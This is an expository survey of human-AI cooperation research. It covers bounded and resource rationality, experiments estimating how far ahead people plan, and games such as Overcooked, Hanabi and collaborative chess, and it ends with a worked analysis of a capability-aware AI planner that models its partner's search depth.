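# Human-AI teams and the limits of human planning

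## Shared tasks and people with limited computation

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that work on the same task and depend on each other's actions to finish it. Hand and brain, a casual form of chess, has a similar arrangement, though both partners are usually people. They play one side together. The stronger player, the brain, names a type of piece, such as "knight". The weaker player, the hand, then decides which knight to move and where, without any other guidance from the brain.

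A brain that looks only for the best move can easily name the wrong piece, because the hand may not find that move. Suppose one knight move gives the team a 90% chance of winning, every other knight move gives 40%, and any rook move gives 70%. If the hand finds the good knight move half the time, naming the knight gives a 65% chance of winning, so naming the rook is better. Naming the knight is better only if the hand finds the good move more than 60% of the time. Strong players already reason this way. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often picks worse moves because they suit his partner better. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) cites his remark as being in the spirit of its own work on chess programs.

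The two players share a goal and see the same board, but they have a capacity mismatch, meaning that one can compute more than the other and so search further ahead. This gap can be very wide when the stronger partner is an AI system, and it raises three separate questions about the person: what the hand can work out alone, which positions the hand can carry on from after the brain has chosen, and whether the hand wants to play this way. For example, a player may cope well with a cautious partner but still find the game dull.

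### The task as a game with one score

The usual formal description is a cooperative Markov game, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, define under the name multi-agent Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation;
- a set of actions for each partner, $a_H$ for the human and $a_M$ for the machine;
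- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- one reward function $R(s)$, which both partners share.

Games with turns fit the same scheme: the partner who is waiting has only one action, to do nothing.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. It need not be a good rule, and a beginner's habits are a policy too. In a game with hidden information, a player's policy can depend only on what that player has seen. The value of a state is the total reward that the team can expect from there on, and it takes two policies to calculate it:

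$$V^{\pi_H,\pi_M}(s) = E\left[\,R(s_0) + R(s_1) + \dots + R(s_N) \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the last step of the game, and the expectation is over the randomness in the game and in the two policies. The machine's best response is the $\pi_M$ that maximizes this value given the $\pi_H$ that the person actually follows. If $\pi_H$ changes, the best response may change too, so "the optimal move" in a team is only defined once we specify who moves next and how they choose their moves.

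Overestimating a person's play does an AI less harm when the two compete than when they cooperate. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small game trees in which the AI chooses a branch and the person then chooses an outcome. In the first tree, the two are opponents, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI chooses a branch that would give it 3 points if the person played perfectly, but the person errs and the AI gets 7. In the second tree, the two share the payoff. The AI chooses a branch expecting the person to pick an outcome worth 8, but the person errs and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

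### Bounded rationality and resource rationality

Economists long modelled human choice by assuming a person who knows the options, can calculate the consequences of each and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this person with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He argued that some constraints on a decision lie within the person making it, and that limits on calculation belong in the description of the problem just as limits on running speed do.

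Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen chess moves, eight by each side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions and for moves that might lead to them, he could examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two middle-game positions.

Simon's work on this subject began with a puzzle about a team. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the programme was for, but they constantly quarrelled over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They did not, and could not, because nobody had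 a way to measure it and their rough ideas of how spending produced results were incompatible.

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by the decision-maker's information, time and computation. Simon's main account of how people manage under such limits is satisficing, in which they set an aspiration level, look through the options one after another and stop at the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might settle on 15,000 dollars as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

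Resource rationality is a later and stricter idea. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. The resource-rational way of thinking is the one that, of all those a given mind could run, has the best expected result after taking into account the time and effort it requires. They took the idea from artificial intelligence, where researchers call a program bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) have since written a book on the theory, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

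Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists who catalogue human biases have often invoked bounded rationality without specifying which limits apply or how they constrain performance. A principle that vague fits endlessly many possible minds. A resource-rational model has to state the limits first and then derive the behaviour from them. For the house seller, the modeller would write down the cost of waiting and the likely spread of offers, then work out which acceptance price does best on average.

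Simon showed that selling a house can be written as an optimisation problem that includes search costs, but he distrusted this approach. To solve the problem, the seller must estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation that was already too complicated to optimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the same division in economics, where many still treat a bounded agent as a maximiser with extra constraints, while Simon wanted to know how people search and when they stop.

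The objection is strong against any claim that people carry out such calculations in their heads. It is weaker against resource rationality as a standard that the modeller computes from outside, since habit and experience could bring a person close to the optimum without any calculation. Simon allowed that, in the long run, aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as optimisation with search costs. But satisficing and resource rationality give an AI system different starting points for predicting its partner. A satisficer stops at the first move that looks good enough, while a resource-rational player thinks longer when more thought is likely to improve the choice, and so should search deeper in a sharp position than in a quiet one. Experimenters can measure how deep people search.

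### Other reasons for a poor move

Bounded rationality covers more than limited computation. Simon listed three ways people fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences. Only the third is strictly a limit on computation. Bad moves in a shared task can also have causes unrelated to such limits.

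| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | A chess player sees every piece, knows the rules and wants to win, but misses a forced win eight moves deep. | More time, or a simpler position |
| Ignorance | A Hanabi player throws away the only white 5 because nobody has told her what it is. | Information |
| A different goal | A chess player gives up a safe win for a beautiful sacrifice. | Agreement on the aim |
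| Carelessness | A player in a cooking game knows that the pot needs an onion and presses the wrong key. | Attention |

Designers need to distinguish limited planning from a different goal or a lack of knowledge because each calls for a different kind of help. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, want an AI partner to understand a person's goals, plans, resource limits and beliefs, including false ones. An AI that mistakes limited planning for a different goal will help the person towards something they don't want, while one that mistakes it for ignorance will explain facts they already know.

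A series of moves can reveal the cause of a player's mistakes, which a single bad move rarely does. Slips follow no regular pattern, while a player who looks three steps ahead will repeatedly miss what happens on the fourth. Computer simulations can isolate the computational limit completely. In the experiments of *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), two artificial players, an expert and a novice, take turns. They have the same actions and the same reward, and each knows everything about the environment and what the other has done. They differ only in that the expert searches more steps ahead. No experiment with people can isolate the limit this completely, because a person who searches less deeply usually also knows less about the game.

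### Overcooked, Hanabi and collaborative chess

Much of the research on such teams uses games, which give every team a score and let experimenters swap one partner for another. Three games appear repeatedly.

*Overcooked* is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a standard round lasts 400 steps. At every step, each player moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Both players act at the same time, and the game does not pause while they think.

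The kitchen's floor plan determines what kind of coordination the players need. In a cramped room they mostly have to keep out of each other's way. In another layout neither player can deliver a soup alone, so one has to hand ingredients to the other. Carroll and colleagues use a third layout, which gives each player an advantage at a different job, to show how a plan can fail. A cooked soup is waiting and another pot is partly full. The best joint plan is for the person to add an onion and for the AI to deliver the soup, but the person is standing next to the dishes and seems about to pick one up. An AI that plans as if the person will play perfectly keeps walking towards its own dishes, so both end up fetching a dish for the same soup.

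*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in games with four or five players, and try to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5.

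On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player picks a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins a token back, and draw a new one.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

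A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many researchers count the cards played up to that point instead, so scores from different studies are not always comparable. A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. To do this, they have to remember who knows what and work out why a teammate chose that hint over another. Researchers still use the game to study people with AI partners. *The Convention Gap* (2026) covers 15,472 human plays from 2,035 games between people and AI partners.

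Collaborative chess has two forms, hand and brain and a variant that Hamade and colleagues call the stochastic tag team. In both, each side has a strong and a weak player. In the tag team, a coin flip before every move decides which of them makes it, and they may not consult. The strong player therefore has to leave positions that the weak one can handle, since the weak one may have to make the next move. Hamade and colleagues used both forms to build skill-compatible agents, which are strong programs that choose moves a weaker partner can follow up on. Chess has no hidden information or private signals to decode, which makes it the best of the three games for studying depth of search.

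### Self-play and convention

Many of the AI players in this research learned by self-play, or playing with copies of themselves. This method needs no human data and has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Theory supports its use in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, but these equilibria are interchangeable. A program that has learned its half of any one of them is guaranteed a minimum average result against any opponent.

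Bard and colleagues point out that cooperation offers no such guarantee. A shared task often has several workable conventions, or ways to coordinate, and each succeeds only if both partners follow it. Two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they get in each other's way if they walk in opposite directions. Some equilibria are also bad. If no Hanabi player expects hints to mean anything, nobody has a reason to give meaningful hints or to start paying attention to them.

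Human conventions in Hanabi tend to have reasons that a newcomer could work out. If a teammate uses a scarce hint token to point out a single red card, the card is probably playable, because otherwise there was little point in mentioning it. Beginners make this inference in their first game. Conventions learned through self-play need no such reason. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi programs that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card in the teammate's hand is playable. This works between two copies of the program, but no person would understand it at once. More thinking time would not help much, since nothing in the rules connects those colours with the newest card. Even a partner with unlimited computation would have the same difficulty if it had trained on another convention.

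## How far ahead people plan

Planning depth is the number of future steps a planner takes into account before acting. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee et al., 2015) illustrates it with a small tree of disks. From the start, a player can step left to a disk worth 16 points or right to one worth 64. The left disk leads to one worth 81, while the best disk after the right one is worth 16. A player who plans one step ahead goes right and finishes with 80 points, while a player who sees the same disks but plans two steps ahead goes left and finishes with 97.

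A player with depth $d$ has to treat everything after step $d$ as worthless or make a rough guess at its value. The estimated value of a path is then

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_d + h(s_d)$$

where $r_1$ to $r_d$ are the rewards of the steps that the player has worked out, $s_d$ is the situation after those steps, and $h$ is the guess. A chess beginner's guess might be a count of the pieces on each side. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe planners whose guess comes from habit, meaning the average of what a situation has brought in the past. A player who guesses well can do well without looking far, so weak play does not always mean shallow planning.

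### Why depth is expensive

With three options at every step, there are 9 paths two steps long and 729 paths six steps long. In general, $b$ options at each of $d$ steps give $b^d$ paths, so each extra step multiplies the number of paths to consider by $b$.

| Options at each step | Paths at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 729 |
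| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

Breadth is the number of options that a player considers at each step. Considering two options instead of three cuts the number of paths at depth 6 from 729 to 64, while stopping two steps earlier would still leave 81 paths. A player who prunes reduces breadth selectively, dropping a branch that looks unpromising along with everything behind it. The player can miss a good outcome this way. In the disk tree, a player who drops the 16 because it looks poor will never find the 81 behind it.

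Random error and poor memory can also lower a score without reducing planning depth. A player may work out the better path and then touch the wrong disk. Someone who misremembers a rule may search three steps ahead and get all three wrong. Memory can also limit depth, because a deeper search requires keeping more unfinished paths in mind.

### Inferring depth from choices

Researchers cannot directly observe how far ahead a person is thinking, and their estimates for the same kind of player vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies in which top chess players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

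Researchers now often estimate how far ahead a person plans by building several artificial planners that differ only in how many steps ahead they look. The researchers then calculate how probable each planner makes the person's actual choices, and use the planning depth that makes those choices most probable as the estimate. Because people make mistakes, the planners usually have to make some too.

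Suppose someone solves ten puzzles like the disk tree, where a planner with depth one goes right and a planner with depth two goes left. Suppose also that each planner mistakenly goes the other way one time in ten. If the person goes left eight times, the choices are more than 500,000 times as probable under depth two as under depth one. If the person goes left five times, the choices are equally probable under both depths, and the person may be guessing or may be planning two steps ahead on some puzzles and one on others.

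The method works only on puzzles where planners of different depths make different choices. Snider and colleagues therefore had a computer rearrange their disks until the paths of different planners overlapped about half as much as they did in random layouts. A harder problem is that the method always picks one of the candidate planners, so it estimates a depth even for a person who follows a rule that isn't among them.

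### Looking further or replanning more often

In the experiment by Snider and colleagues, a triangular grid of disks, twelve rows deep, scrolled down a touchscreen. Participants touched one disk in each row, choosing between the two just above their last choice. Larger disks earned more, from 1 to 81 points. The grid moved three times as quickly in the fast condition as in the slow one. The artificial planners varied in depth $d$ and in how many steps $r$ they took before making a new plan.

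In the slow condition, people scored about as well as a planner that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step. They also matched one that looked five rows ahead but replanned only every three or four steps. In the fast condition, the matching planners looked two rows ahead and replanned every time, or looked three rows ahead and carried out the whole plan before making another. Snider and colleagues explain this as a fixed budget of computation. A planner that adds up every path separately needs about

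$$W = \frac{(d+1)\,2^d}{r}$$

operations per step. Looking two rows ahead and replanning each time costs 12 operations. Looking three rows ahead and replanning every third step costs about 11, which is nearly the same.

Going left and then right on this grid leads to the same disk as going right and then left, so a planner can keep the better of the two paths and forget the other. With this shortcut, a first plan five rows deep takes 45 operations instead of 192. People's scores better fitted the method without this shortcut, which is surprising because they took only about a second per touch.

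Several combinations of $d$ and $r$ earn the same score, so matching scores cannot show that people traded depth for fresher plans. When Snider and colleagues compared individual moves instead, replanning at every step fitted best in the middle rows. Using only the moves that a single depth could explain, they estimated that people planned 3.3 rows ahead in the slow condition and 2.8 in the fast one. Two of the six participants had co-written the paper, and all six had completed a training session the day before. The effect of time pressure is more convincing than any single estimate of depth, because people looked less far ahead in the fast condition by every measure used.

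Planning further ahead did not always produce a better score. In simulations, looking five rows ahead whenever possible earned 90% of the available points, while the best mixture of shallow and deep planning earned 93%. A planner that looks only a fixed number of rows ahead can give up points now to reach a large disk in the last row it considers, then find few points beyond it.

### Matching depth to the problem

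Eluchans and colleagues asked whether people plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Their participants traced a route with a finger on a phone, starting from a home point and collecting every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each map and earned more points for finishing sooner. Always going to the nearest gem worked on some maps but led to a dead end on others, which only someone who planned several gems ahead could avoid.

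An artificial planner's depth was the number of gems it considered at a time. A planner with depth five listed every route to five gems, followed the shortest and then planned again from where it stopped. A map's minimum depth was the smallest depth that gave a planner any chance of solving it. The participants did not know the minimum depths of the 90 maps, which ranged from one to eight.

People could back out of a wrong turn, so Eluchans and colleagues counted only the gems each person collected before first turning back, as a sign of the initial plan. They compared these counts with 500 runs of each planner. For each minimum depth that maps required, the planner with exactly that depth most often fitted best. A planner that adapted its depth to the map also fitted better than any fixed-depth planner. People still solved fewer of the maps that required more depth.

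It is unclear how people could know, before solving the map, how far ahead to plan. They might judge this from a quick look at the layout, or they might try planning one gem ahead, then two, and so on until a plan works. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

A further test by Eluchans and colleagues weakens the main result. Planners that sometimes took a random step fitted people's behaviour better than nearly error-free ones, and they needed more randomness to do so on maps that required more depth. Among these noisy planners, the one that adapted its depth fitted no better than the one that always looked eight gems ahead. People may adjust their depth to the map, or they may always try to plan the whole route and make more mistakes when it is hard. The analysis also covers only the 65 of the 160 people who signed up who tried at least 80 maps, and people who persist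 that long may be unusually willing to plan.

### When further thought is worth the time

A resource-rational player, as described earlier, should think longer when thinking is likely to improve the choice. Sezener and colleagues give a rule for deciding when to look one step further. Let $\mu_A$ be the current estimate for option $A$, $\mu_A^*$ the estimate after looking further, and $m$ the estimate for the best alternative. The expected gain is

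$$E\left[\max(\mu_A^*,\, m)\right] - \max(\mu_A,\, m)$$

Suppose a chess player thinks that one move gives a 60% chance of winning and another gives 55%. Looking further at the second move will show that its true value is either 75% or 35%, with equal probability. If it is 75%, the player switches to the second move, and if it is 35%, the player keeps the first move and its 60% chance. The average chance of winning is then 67.5%, so looking further adds 7.5 percentage points. If the second move could only turn out to be worth 58% or 52%, looking further would add nothing, because the player would choose the first move either way. The player should search while the gain exceeds the value of the time it takes, which Sezener and colleagues set at the average reward the player could have earned in that time.

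The evidence is theoretical. In a simulated maze, a planner with no experience searched almost evenly in all directions, while one that had already sampled some routes concentrated on those leading to the goal. The rule assumes that a planner can estimate the gain from a search before searching, and that estimating takes less effort than searching.

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested the general idea on 12.49 million online games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best after a one-level search and the move that looked best after much deeper searches. They used the difference in winning chances between the two moves to measure how much thinking could help.

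Players thought longer when thinking could help more, under all eleven time limits. In games where each player had ten minutes in total, the average time per move rose by about 6.7 seconds as the possible gain went from zero to 40 percentage points. In one-minute games, it rose by about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was only modestly stronger among better players.

Players cannot know how much a search will help until they have made it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected gain, which accounted for how uncertain the first impression of each move was. The expected gain predicted thinking time better. Players thought longer when there was reason to doubt the first-glance move, even if that move was the best one.

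Russek and colleagues also measured the downside of thinking longer in chess, by calculating how much a player's chances of winning fell as the clock ran down. Real players were slowest in the middle of their allotted time, whereas a player who balanced this loss against the benefit of more thought would move faster and faster as time ran out. One likely reason for the difference is that players know their opening moves in advance. Still, people broadly seem to spend more time on positions where it helps. This doesn't show that they search deeper in those positions, since a player can use ten extra seconds to look further along one line, consider another move or check the same line twice.

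### Skill

Chess is too complex for precise estimates of how far ahead players plan, while many laboratory tasks limit planning because they end after two or three steps. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game of intermediate difficulty. Two players take turns placing tokens on a board of four by nine squares, and each tries to get four in a row (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021, manuscript). The rules are new to most people and quick to learn, so players can improve during a study.

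The researchers fitted a model that makes a quick assessment of each position and then refines it by searching a tree of moves. They checked the model against players' choices, response times and eye movements. A rule unrelated to planning is therefore less likely to be mistaken for it, because the rule would also have to match where people looked and how long they took. The main result, according to *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, was that players searched deeper as their skill improved.

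The finding bears on an old dispute about whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise more. According to one influential theory, chess experts remember thousands of familiar groups of pieces along with the moves that suit them. Greater search depth is compatible with this theory. Russek and colleagues mention the argument that recognition makes deeper search possible, because someone who sees five pieces as one familiar formation has less to keep in mind and so may be able to follow a line further. Practice can improve both $d$ and $h$, and an expert may need less depth than a beginner to find the same move.

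### Age, noise and unlikely outcomes

*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (Steffen, Marković and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 adults under 40 with 27 over 60. Participants flew a spaceship around six planets, some of which added fuel while others used it up. At each step they could move to the next planet, which always worked, or jump to a more distant one according to a pattern they had memorised. Jumps sometimes missed. Each puzzle allowed two or three steps. The planners modelled in the analysis looked one, two or three steps ahead.

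The younger group planned 2.1 steps ahead on average, and the older group planned 1.8. The older group also chose more randomly and scored 38% of the maximum, compared with 58% for the younger group. Differences in spatial working memory and processing speed did not explain the difference in planning depth.

Steffen and colleagues suspect that effort was part of the explanation. Most people planned two or more steps ahead in the three-step puzzles but fewer than two in the two-step puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average in a two-step puzzle cannot exceed two and any lapse lowers it. Memory is another possible explanation. The planners all knew the jump pattern perfectly, but someone who had forgotten part of it might search three steps ahead and still choose like someone who looked only one step ahead. Steffen and colleagues could not exclude this, and they did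 not control for experience with computers.

*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 younger and 50 older adults on a later version of the task. The two groups reported playing computer games about equally often. Every puzzle had three steps, and the study looked for pruning as well as depth. A jump reached its target 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, and otherwise landed on one of the target's two neighbours. A move has one possible result and a jump has three, so a full search has to cover four branches at each step, or 64 over three steps. A player who assumes that every jump will succeed has only eight to consider.

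Planning models that ignored unlikely landings predicted people's choices better than models that considered every possible landing, and there was no clear evidence that the two age groups differed. In simulations, this shortcut did not reduce performance when jumps succeeded 90% of the time, and it still achieved 89% of the best possible performance when they succeeded half the time.

The spaceship players ignored unlikely outcomes, which is different from ignoring moves that look bad. Their behavior is therefore compatible with the results of Snider and colleagues, who tested whether people ignored small disks or sought only large ones and found no evidence of either. The grid in that study had no chance events, so it could not show whether people ignore unlikely outcomes.

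Assuming that people pruned in this way, Sass and colleagues estimated that the younger group planned about 2.2 steps ahead and the older group about 1.5. The older group again chose more randomly. They also disliked uncertain jumps much more. Based on the average estimates, a 90% chance of 100 points was worth about 36 points to them and about 75 to the younger group. An observer who measured only scores might mistake this randomness and dislike of risk for shallow planning. Neither study included anyone between 40 and 60 or followed anyone over time.

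### Fitted planners and human thought

Eluchans and colleagues say they do not claim that people use the simple planning procedure in their paper, and their results show that people chose routes differently. The artificial planners always took the shortest route to the next gems, while people preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when this made the route longer. Such a route leaves more alternatives if the plan fails. A planner with the right depth could therefore predict how many gems a person would collect and still be wrong about the path.

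Researchers also represent a limited horizon in different ways. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists three: stopping at a fixed depth, limiting the number of situations a planner may examine, and cutting off branches at random. In their own experiments, people searched mazes for a hidden exit, and Kryven and colleagues represented the limit by giving later costs less weight. If each observation counts half as much as the one before it, the fourth has an eighth of the weight of the first, and the weight never reaches zero. A planner that works this way therefore has no single depth to compare with "two steps" in the spaceship task. Planners with a limited horizon explained people's departures from the best route better than the alternatives did, though errors in judging numbers and probabilities may also have contributed.

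Even experiments that use the same method differ in what they count as a step. A step was a row of disks in one experiment, a gem in another and a planet in a third, so comparing depths across these experiments doesn't show which participants planned further ahead. Planning depth also varied with time pressure, skill and age, and perhaps with the problem. An AI system would therefore need an estimate for the particular person, task and speed. A later section describes statistical models for making one.

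### Planning with a partner present

In all these experiments, people worked alone or played against an opponent. A partner who acts at the same time adds to the possibilities a planner has to consider. In the simplified *Overcooked* kitchen, each cook has six possible actions at every step, so a cook working alone has 216 possible sequences over three steps. With a second cook, there are 36 combinations at each step and 46,656 sequences over three steps. A person who knows exactly what the partner will do has only 216 to consider, so a predictable partner makes it easier to plan ahead. People also differ in how well they can reason about another mind. The game never pauses, which adds the kind of time pressure that reduced planning depth in the disk task.

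A partner's actions also determine which problems the person has to solve next. In the gem experiment, two maps of the same size could differ greatly in difficulty because one required planning one gem ahead and the other five. If an AI partner's move turns an easy position into one that requires planning five steps ahead, a person who could have managed the easy position may fail.

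## When a partner that plans further makes the team worse

Replacing a weak player with a stronger one can lower a team's score, even when both partners have the same goal and can see everything. *Toward Capability-Aware Cooperation for Decentralized Planning* (Jin, Hong and Rinard, 2022) demonstrates this with two small computer games. In each, an expert program plays with a novice program that differs only in searching fewer steps ahead.

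### Wall of Fire and Narrow Tunnel

In Wall of Fire, the players take turns moving a single avatar one square at a time. The team loses 2 points for each move onto a fire tile and gains 100 for each move onto a coin, which then disappears. A band of fire separates the neutral area where the avatar starts from the coins. A game lasts 20 turns, ten for each player. The expert searches 20 steps ahead and the novice searches two.

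Two experts cross the fire in five steps and spend the other fifteen collecting coins:

$$5 \times (-2) + 15 \times 100 = 1490$$

Two novices see only fire ahead, so they stay in the neutral area and score 0. When an expert plays with a novice, the expert steps into the fire, assuming its partner will keep going. The novice sees a penalty only for going on, so it steps back. The expert then plans again with the same assumption and steps back into the fire. The expert does this ten times, the novice undoes each step, and the team loses 20 points.

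In Narrow Tunnel, each player controls one avatar. The red avatar earns 30 points for a red coin, and the blue avatar earns 1 point for a blue coin. An avatar that takes a coin of the other color earns nothing, and the coin disappears. The best plan is for blue to wait while red goes through the tunnel. A novice with a search depth of 10 can't find this plan because the red coins are too far from the red avatar, at eight steps. Two novices therefore send blue through to its own coins, which are six steps away. If a novice controls blue and an expert with a search depth of 30 controls red, the avatars meet in the middle of the tunnel and neither gives way.

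| Team | Wall of Fire | Narrow Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Two novices | 0 | 4 |
| Two experts | 1490 | 90 |
| Novice and ordinary expert | −20 | 0 |
| Novice and capability-aware expert | −2 | 4 |

Each score is the median of five runs. The capability-aware expert in the last row keeps an estimate of how far its partner searches.

Jin and colleagues designed both games to produce this failure, so the scores show that it can happen but not how often. The team could also lose far more points. If each fire tile took away 200 points, crossing would still be worth 500 points to a planner that always looks 20 steps ahead, and the team would lose 2,000 points over ten failed attempts.

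### The argument for modelling a partner's limits

The case for building an AI system that models its partner's limits has four premises:

1. The AI's best action depends on what its partner does next.
2. What the partner does next depends on the partner's limits as well as the partner's goals.
3. Those limits produce regular errors.
4. The AI can infer the limits well enough, and soon enough, to use them.

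If all four hold, an AI that models limits should do better than one that models only goals. Each can fail.

A step into the fire leads to 1490 points if the partner goes on and loses 2 if the partner turns back, so the AI's best action there depends on its partner. This dependence disappears when the partners' jobs don't interact, as with two cooks in separate kitchens whose soups count towards one total. It also matters less when the AI is skilled enough for the team to do well mostly through the AI's own play. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that the success of teams of people and AI players in the video games *Dota* and *Capture the Flag* came more from the AI players' individual skill than from coordination with people.

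A partner's planning limits affect the next move only when the task exceeds them. If the wall of fire were one tile thick, a novice standing on it would see the coins and keep walking. A partner may also act on advice instead of its own search. If an AI could say "keep going right" to a person who trusted it, the person could do so without seeing the coins, but the games of Jin and colleagues allow no messages.

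Even when an AI knows someone's limits accurately, several moves may still be likely. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of limit, on which actions a partner can perform at all. In its version of *Overcooked*, a partner might be unable to chop, for example, or to handle plates. As the AI's estimates of a simulated partner's abilities improved, it gave the partner fewer impossible jobs. But two of the three types of partner still had to correct the AI's choices about as often as before. The work could be divided in several equally good ways, and the AI could not tell from the partner's abilities which one the partner would choose.

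If human errors were just random slips, an AI could account for them with a single error rate and would gain nothing by estimating planning depth. Collins and colleagues argue that limited time, memory and attention lead to systematic biases, and that people are neither perfectly rational nor too unpredictable to model. The experiments on people planning alone partly support this. Players in the spaceship task consistently ignored unlikely landings, which is a systematic error. In the gem task, however, a noisy planner that always looked eight gems ahead explained people's routes as well as one that adapted its depth to the map.

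The hardest requirement is inferring a player's limits soon enough, as Tisnikar and colleagues' recordings of human play show. Fifteen people each played 15 rounds of their *Overcooked* game with some actions disabled. A program then estimated from the recordings which of ten abilities each player had. It simulated a round with a candidate set of abilities and kept the set if the result resembled the actual round.

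When the program computed one best plan for each guess, its average errors for the three types of restriction were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46. People often reached the goal by another route, so the program rejected correct guesses. When it compared each round with up to 50 varied plans, the errors fell to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27.

This is a large improvement on a poor starting point. Judging by the values, the error is probably the share of the ten abilities that the program got wrong. If so, assuming that everyone can do everything would also do fairly well. A player who could not handle any of the three vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, so the assumption would have an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the better method. The analysis was also done after the games, so no AI had to act on an estimate while a person waited.

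### How the capability-aware expert works

Jin and colleagues' ordinary expert plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a common method that builds a tree of possible future moves. The method searches mostly the promising branches and estimates the value of distant positions by playing random moves from them. The capability-aware expert also has a belief about its partner's search depth, and it changes the search in two ways.

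The first change is to the rewards. Let $p(k)$ be the probability, according to the expert, that the partner's maximum search depth is exactly $k$ steps. The probability that the partner can see a reward $d$ steps away is then

$$P(d) = p(d) + p(d+1) + p(d+2) + \dots$$

and the expert counts a reward $r$ at that distance as only $P(d) \times r$. A coin worth 100 points that the partner has a 20% chance of seeing counts as 20.

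The second change lets the expert learn from each of its partner's moves. It keeps a tally for every search depth up to its own. The tally for its own depth starts at a positive number $\alpha$ and the others start at zero, so the expert begins by assuming that its partner searches as deeply as it does. After each partner move, the expert works out which search depths would have made that move the best choice. If there are $n$ such depths, it adds $1/n$ to the tally of each. If there are none, it adds 1 to the tally for its own depth, because the partner may see something the expert cannot. It then divides each tally by the total to get the new probabilities.

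When the novice makes its first decision in Wall of Fire, the expert has just moved the avatar onto the first fire tile, and four more lie between it and the first coin. Turning back is the best move for a planner that looks up to four steps ahead and a mistake for one that looks five or more. The novice turns back, and the expert adds a total of 1 to its tallies for planning depths of up to four steps. Jin and colleagues report that the expert lost 2 points and that this single retreat was enough to make it stay in the neutral area with the novice.

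### How much the starting belief matters

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how confident the expert has to be before it gives up on the coins. Suppose it believes that the novice searches 20 steps ahead with probability $p$ and two steps ahead otherwise. Suppose also that it values later rewards as highly as early ones. On the direct path, the first two fire tiles count in full, because the novice would see them in either case. The expert multiplies the other three fire tiles and the fifteen coins by $p$:

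$$2 \times (-2) + p\,\left[\,3 \times (-2) + 15 \times 100\,\right] = -4 + 1494p$$

The path looks worthwhile whenever $p$ is above about 0.003. An expert that is 99% sure its partner is a novice still values the path at about 11 points and steps into the fire again.

It may take many retreats for the tallies to bring $p$ down that far. After $m$ retreats, the probability of a 20-step partner is $\alpha/(\alpha+m)$. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is still 9% after ten retreats, and by then the game is over. The expert would give up after one retreat only if $\alpha$ were roughly 0.003 or less. Jin and colleagues do not report the value they used.

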